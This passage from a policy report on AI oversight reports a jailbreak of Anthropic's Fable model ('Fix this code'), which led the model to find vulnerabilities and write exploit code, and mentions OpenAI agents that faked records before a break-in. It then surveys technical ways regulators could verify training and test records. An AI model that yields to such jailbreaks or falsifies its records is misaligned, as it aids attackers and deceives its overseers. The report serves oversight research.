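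It is unclear whether Amazon tested Fable on its own initiative. Fortune (2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. It also cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's method. If the government did ask for the test, it was a rough version of the testing that approval regulation requires, done after launch instead of before. No results from any earlier government tests of the two models appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether Amazon found something the government's testers had missed.

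The administration presented the flaw as serious and Anthropic as uncooperative. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said the government had warned Anthropic and Dario Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

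Anthropic argued that the flaw gave attackers little they didn't already have. It wrote that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities.

Critics outside the company thought the government had overreacted. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions software defenders normally ask. Fortune (2026) reported that the technique came down to the words "Fix this code". An unnamed source told Axios that no AI company would now risk upsetting the White House.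 The Decoder cites a source who thought officials were reacting partly to what they saw as Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" about the release.

Anthropic and Moussouris had both read Amazon's report, and the government knew of its findings, yet they disagreed about how dangerous Fable was. More access to test results would not have settled the disagreement without an agreed standard for how much help to attackers is too much. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was relevant to such a standard, and an approval regulator could have required that comparison before the launch. Amazon was also an awkward source for officials, since it develops competing models and rents computing power to Anthropic.

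The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to restore Fable worldwide the next day, according to DW. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Anthropic agreed to add cybersecurity safeguards after talks with the government. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Another developer could not use that description to test its own model. The government had not published the original order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*” examined the case.

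### Employees as a source

None of these accounts describes an employee of an AI developer telling officials about an incident before the company or another firm did. An employee may have tried, since a confidential report might never become public. Amazon's warning came from outside Anthropic, from a chief executive who could speak to the Treasury secretary the same day.

Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 staff at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, and that an Anthropic researcher resigned over safety concerns. Officials can learn from public protests like these that people inside the industry are worried, but the protests don't replace a report about a particular test or model.

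The OpenAI team that saw the agents' messages in May could have given officials the earliest warning. SB 53 protects some employees who report a specific and substantial danger, but the notes agents left each other about missing files may not have looked like one. The significance of the notes became clear only after the break-in, when investigators could consider them alongside the alerts from June and July.

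## Technical trials of verification

Officials learned most of what they know about the 2026 break-ins from the developers' records, some of which OpenAI's agents had faked. Researchers are working on ways to check such records without trusting the company or making it reveal its models, data or methods. Much of this work is meant for treaties between rival countries that do not trust each other's hardware. A national regulator has an easier job because it can punish a company that refuses to cooperate.

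Nearly all the methods use a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the fingerprint. A developer can therefore give a regulator the fingerprint of a model and keep the model secret. If the developer later has to produce the model, the regulator can check that it is the same one.

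| Method | What it can confirm | Object of observation | Furthest stage by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints on chips, with inspections | No large undeclared training run took place | Development | Proposal |
| Re-running parts of a training run | A model came from the training its developer declared | Development | Working system, up to 2 billion parameters |
| Evaluation in secure hardware | A certain model got a certain score on a certain test | Results | Prototype, 8 billion parameters |
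| Zero-knowledge proofs | A hidden model got a certain score | Results | Partial prototypes, mostly up to 13 billion parameters |
| Workload classification | Chips are training a model and not just running one | Development | Measurements on single chips |
| Registers and tamper-evident logs | Nobody has deleted a recorded test | Testing | Mature technique, not yet a regulatory system for AI tests |

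### Fingerprints on the chips

The idea of checking training runs this way goes back to Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which is named after a DeepMind language model. The scheme has four steps:

1. Each AI chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
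3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their fingerprints.
4. The developer shows that each fingerprint fits a declared run. Inspectors check this by repeating short segments of the run on computers that both sides trust.

Somebody also has to track who buys the chips, since inspectors can't choose one they don't know about.

Inspectors need surprisingly few chips. If 1% of them took part in an undeclared run, each random choice has a 99% chance of missing the run. The chance that 300 choices all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the sample includes at least one of the chips with 95% probability. The total number of chips hardly matters, but the share in the undeclared run matters a lot:

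| Share of chips in the undeclared run | Sample for a 95% chance of including one | Sample for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The 32,000 H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations equal about 1.9% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. To detect the run in a fleet the size of OpenAI's, inspectors would have to sample about 160 chips, or about 1,600 for a run at the European threshold of 10²⁵. Both figures assume that every chip in the run saved a fingerprint that the inspectors can read.

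The scheme can show that development took place, but very little else. An evaluation doesn't change a model's weights, so the fingerprints look the same whether the developer tested the model once or ten times. The scheme is also still a proposal, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put this kind of on-chip logging one to five years away.

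### Re-running part of a training record

Researchers have made more progress on Shavit's last step. Anyone with the same model, data and settings can repeat the calculation for each of the many small updates in a training run.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) describe a system they built to record these updates as they happen. For each update, it saves fingerprints of the data used and of the model before and after. It signs every entry and links it to the previous one. It also repeats about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, to check that the recorded data turns one version of the model into the next. The arithmetic is the same as for the chips. The system has only a 1% chance of repeating any particular false update, but if there are 300, it has a 95% chance of repeating at least one.

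Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters by secretly adding, removing or swapping training data. It detected almost every change large enough to meaningfully corrupt a model. For the largest model, it increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%. These are good results for a system that can handle models of this size, but frontier models are probably hundreds of times larger.

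The system suits open models better than secret ones. The verifier needs only the finished model to check whether the developer trained on undeclared data, such as test questions, but it also needs the training data to check a claim that the developer kept a certain piece of data out of training. A regulator could examine the model and the data on the developer's premises, but the developer would have to give officials access to its most valuable files. The practical version also relies on a protected program that runs on the developer's machines.

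An honest repetition may not match the record exactly, because chips add up long lists of numbers in varying order and the rounding errors differ each time. *OVIG* (2026) deals with this by comparing gradients, the calculated directions in which to adjust the parameters, and tolerating differences up to a limit set by experiment. A complete record is also hard to store because it includes a great many copies of the model. In *SciCheck* (2026), a system for scientific work, the researcher uses a single fingerprint to commit to all the copies from one pass through the data, then keeps only the segments chosen for checking.

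A valid record proves where one model came from. It doesn't tell the regulator whether the developer trained nine others.

### Tests inside secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory, called an enclave, that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip can also sign a statement of which program it ran. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used this for evaluations in which the developer won't show the auditor its model and the auditor won't show the developer its questions. Each encrypts its files and sends them to the enclave. The enclave runs the test, and the chip signs a statement that links the score to the fingerprints of the model and the test. The statement goes into a public log. A customer can then check that the model answering their questions is the one that got the score.

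Testing models in an enclave could largely stop a developer from taking a test ten times and reporting only the one pass. The developer can't practise in private on questions it has never seen, though it could practise on similar ones, and the log records every official attempt. The regulator would also have to ignore scores from outside the enclave. Otherwise, the developer could still choose which of those to report.

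The prototype ran on Amazon's cloud with an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on a similar ordinary processor without the enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip. Most of the extra cost therefore came from not using a graphics chip. The biology test described earlier, with 10,000 questions and 10,000 tokens per answer, would cost about $5,800 and take one such machine 20 months. Schnabl and colleagues expect secure graphics chips to reduce the cost to about five times that of an ordinary graphics chip. If speed improves in line with cost, the same test would take about a month and cost $600.

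The model fit into the enclave only after it was compressed, and it then scored 51% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 59% for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. A loss of that size could matter in a test for dangerous abilities. Frontier models also run on many chips at once, which secure graphics chips did not support in 2025. The prototype releases only one overall score, so a regulator that wanted transcripts, as the Raptim case suggests it should, would need the developer's agreement for the enclave to release them.

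### Proofs that keep the model hidden

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. An AI developer could use one to show a regulator that the model with a particular fingerprint gets a particular score on a particular text. The guarantee comes from mathematics, so the regulator doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed such a proof for audits in *zkLLMPoT*. The auditor first states what it will measure and which scores are acceptable. The developer then commits to its model before the auditor chooses the text, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit the test. Finally, the developer calculates the score and proves that the committed model produced it.

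The auditor can measure, for example, how well the model predicts text in a certain field or how it responds to a set of harmful requests. It could also check whether the model predicts a particular passage suspiciously well, a common sign that the passage was in the training data. A regulator could use this check to look for test questions in the training data, an overlap that no company in the transparency index disclosed.

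Liang and colleagues estimate that generating a proof for a passage of 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor can check a proof in less than half a second. An audit of 10,000 passages would take about 15 days on one chip for the 13-billion-parameter model, or less than four hours on 100 chips. But the researchers calculated these times by measuring the main operations separately, using artificial numbers, and adding the results. They did not run the whole proof on a real model.

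Proofs of training take far longer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving a single fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At the upper end, fine-tuning that took 40 minutes would take a month to prove.

The time needed to prove that a model wrote a certain answer is falling quickly. In November 2025, *DiFR* (2025) cited an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days, after 23 days of preparation. Newer systems prove a whole answer at once. Xia and colleagues list one company that reports proving 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single H100. At that rate, 2,000 tokens would take 38 seconds.

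A regulator can also accept a weaker guarantee in return for speed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that checks only a sampled path through the model's calculations. Its commitment and proof took a few milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an earlier full proof on the same model. The new proof was larger, at 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes.

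*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes the most ambitious design, which covers an entire pretraining run. Before training starts, the developer publishes fingerprints of its data, starting weights and training procedure, along with a limit on the number of operations. During the run, the developer publishes fingerprints of intermediate results, and devices on the network cables fingerprint the messages between machines. The auditor then picks random steps, and the developer proves that the declared procedure produced the recorded results. Each proof includes a running total of operations, so a run that exceeds its limit can't produce a valid proof. A regulator could then enforce a compute threshold without relying on the developer's count.

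Nobody has built this design yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, whereas an earlier analysis had put the overhead of such proofs at about 500,000 times that cost. They expect a usable proof of concept in about three years and list 13 unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that use only some of their parameters for each token. All three are common in frontier AI development, so a regulator using the first version would miss a lot of what it needs to see.

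### Telling training from other work

A regulator may only want to know whether a data centre is training models. Under some proposed agreements, companies could run existing models freely but would need permission for large training runs. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that many such proposals assume the two can be told apart, and tries to do so using measurements that chips already report.

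Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used the electrical power drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip to identify its workload. Their classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. A version of the classifier built to resist disguises detected at least 99% of the training in three of the four cases, each time without having been trained on that disguise.

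A classifier that is 97% accurate can still produce mostly false alarms across a whole data centre. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 chips are secretly training a model, and that the classifier is right 97% of the time about both training and other work. It flags 970 of the 1,000, but also 2,970 chips doing other work, so about three in four alarms are false. Repeated readings would help, and so would looking for thousands of chips working in step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) takes the second approach, looking for one dominant run in the total load behind a single meter. It models that load mathematically, so the method still needs a trial in a real data centre.

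*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that inference divides naturally into separate compartments, while frontier training can't be divided this way. A developer could therefore prove that its work is compartmentalised without revealing what the work is.

All these methods can provide evidence of development, with better coverage than satellite images or power bills. But an internal evaluation is inference, so it is hard for a classifier to distinguish from serving customers. Reinforcement learning is also harder to distinguish, because the model spends much of its training time producing answers.

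### Registers and logs of experiments

To find out which tests took place, a regulator would do better with a simpler tool. A register of experiments could work like this:

1. Before a large training run or a planned series of tests, the developer enters it in the register, with the model's fingerprint, the number of attempts and the result that would count as a failure.
2. Software logs every attempt automatically. Each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it.
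3. The developer sends the regulator the newest fingerprint every day.
4. When the work is finished, the regulator recalculates the chain of fingerprints and compares the log with the register.

If a developer runs ten tests and later deletes the nine that failed, the chain of fingerprints no longer leads to the one the regulator already holds. The regulator can also see when a developer registers a series of tests and never reports on it, as with drug trials. The daily fingerprint takes up a few dozen bytes and reveals nothing about the tests, so cost and secrecy are weak arguments against it.

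A log of this kind protects entries from later changes but does not guarantee that they were accurate when recorded. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) includes a similar ledger for training and notes that checking it does not establish that anyone carried out the underlying computation correctly. The regulator would have to combine the log with one of the other methods, for instance by repeating a few of the logged tests.

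The log also can't show a test that was never recorded in it. Software that records every job on the cluster would miss fewer tests than a form that researchers fill in. Comparing the log with the company's cloud bills would not reveal an unlogged ten-second test.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a log that the developer doesn't write. Simple devices on the data centre's network cables would fingerprint all the traffic. The regulator would receive only the fingerprints, and the developer would have to keep the original data or be able to recreate it. Later, the regulator could pick any period and have the developer feed the originals into a sealed computer on the premises, which would repeat the work and report whether the work broke a rule. A developer that couldn't produce the originals would fail the check.

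Of these designs, only this one could in principle reveal a single hidden evaluation. A random check would probably miss a ten-second test, but the fingerprints would remain, and officials who became suspicious a year later could ask about the exact day of the test. The design is still a working draft, which Cankaya published partly so that experts would point out its mistakes.

People can fill some of the gaps in technical verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification, including measures that rely on a company's staff, such as whistleblower programmes, as well as chips and sensors.

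### Cost, security and false alarms

Developers can object that verification would slow them down. With Liu and Sharma's overhead of up to 19%, a 90-day training run could take another 17 days, and a $140 million run could cost $27 million more. Cankaya expects companies and politicians to accept verification equipment only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Some of the slowdown is hard to avoid. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that making the training of a 7-billion-parameter model exactly repeatable slowed it by 1.6% to 8.2%, not including any time spent on checking.

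The security objection is more serious. A model's weights may be worth billions of dollars, and any new device or program that handles them gives thieves another target. Cankaya accepts this and requires that the system not make a data centre less secure, and that no confidential data leave the building, even in encrypted form. Some safeguards also conflict. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on secure chips from several manufacturers so that nobody has to trust just one of them, but a flaw in any one of the chips could then leak the model.

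Another concern is that verification could reveal trade secrets. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that existing proofs of training hide the data and the model but not the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed their system to keep the procedure private, which is one reason the system is so complicated.

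Both sides would worry about false alarms, because a fingerprint that doesn't match might mean that a developer cheated or that a chip made a random error. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for common errors and agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches. An approval regulator would need such a procedure even more than a treaty inspector, because an unexplained mismatch could delay a model's release while the developer's competitors went ahead.
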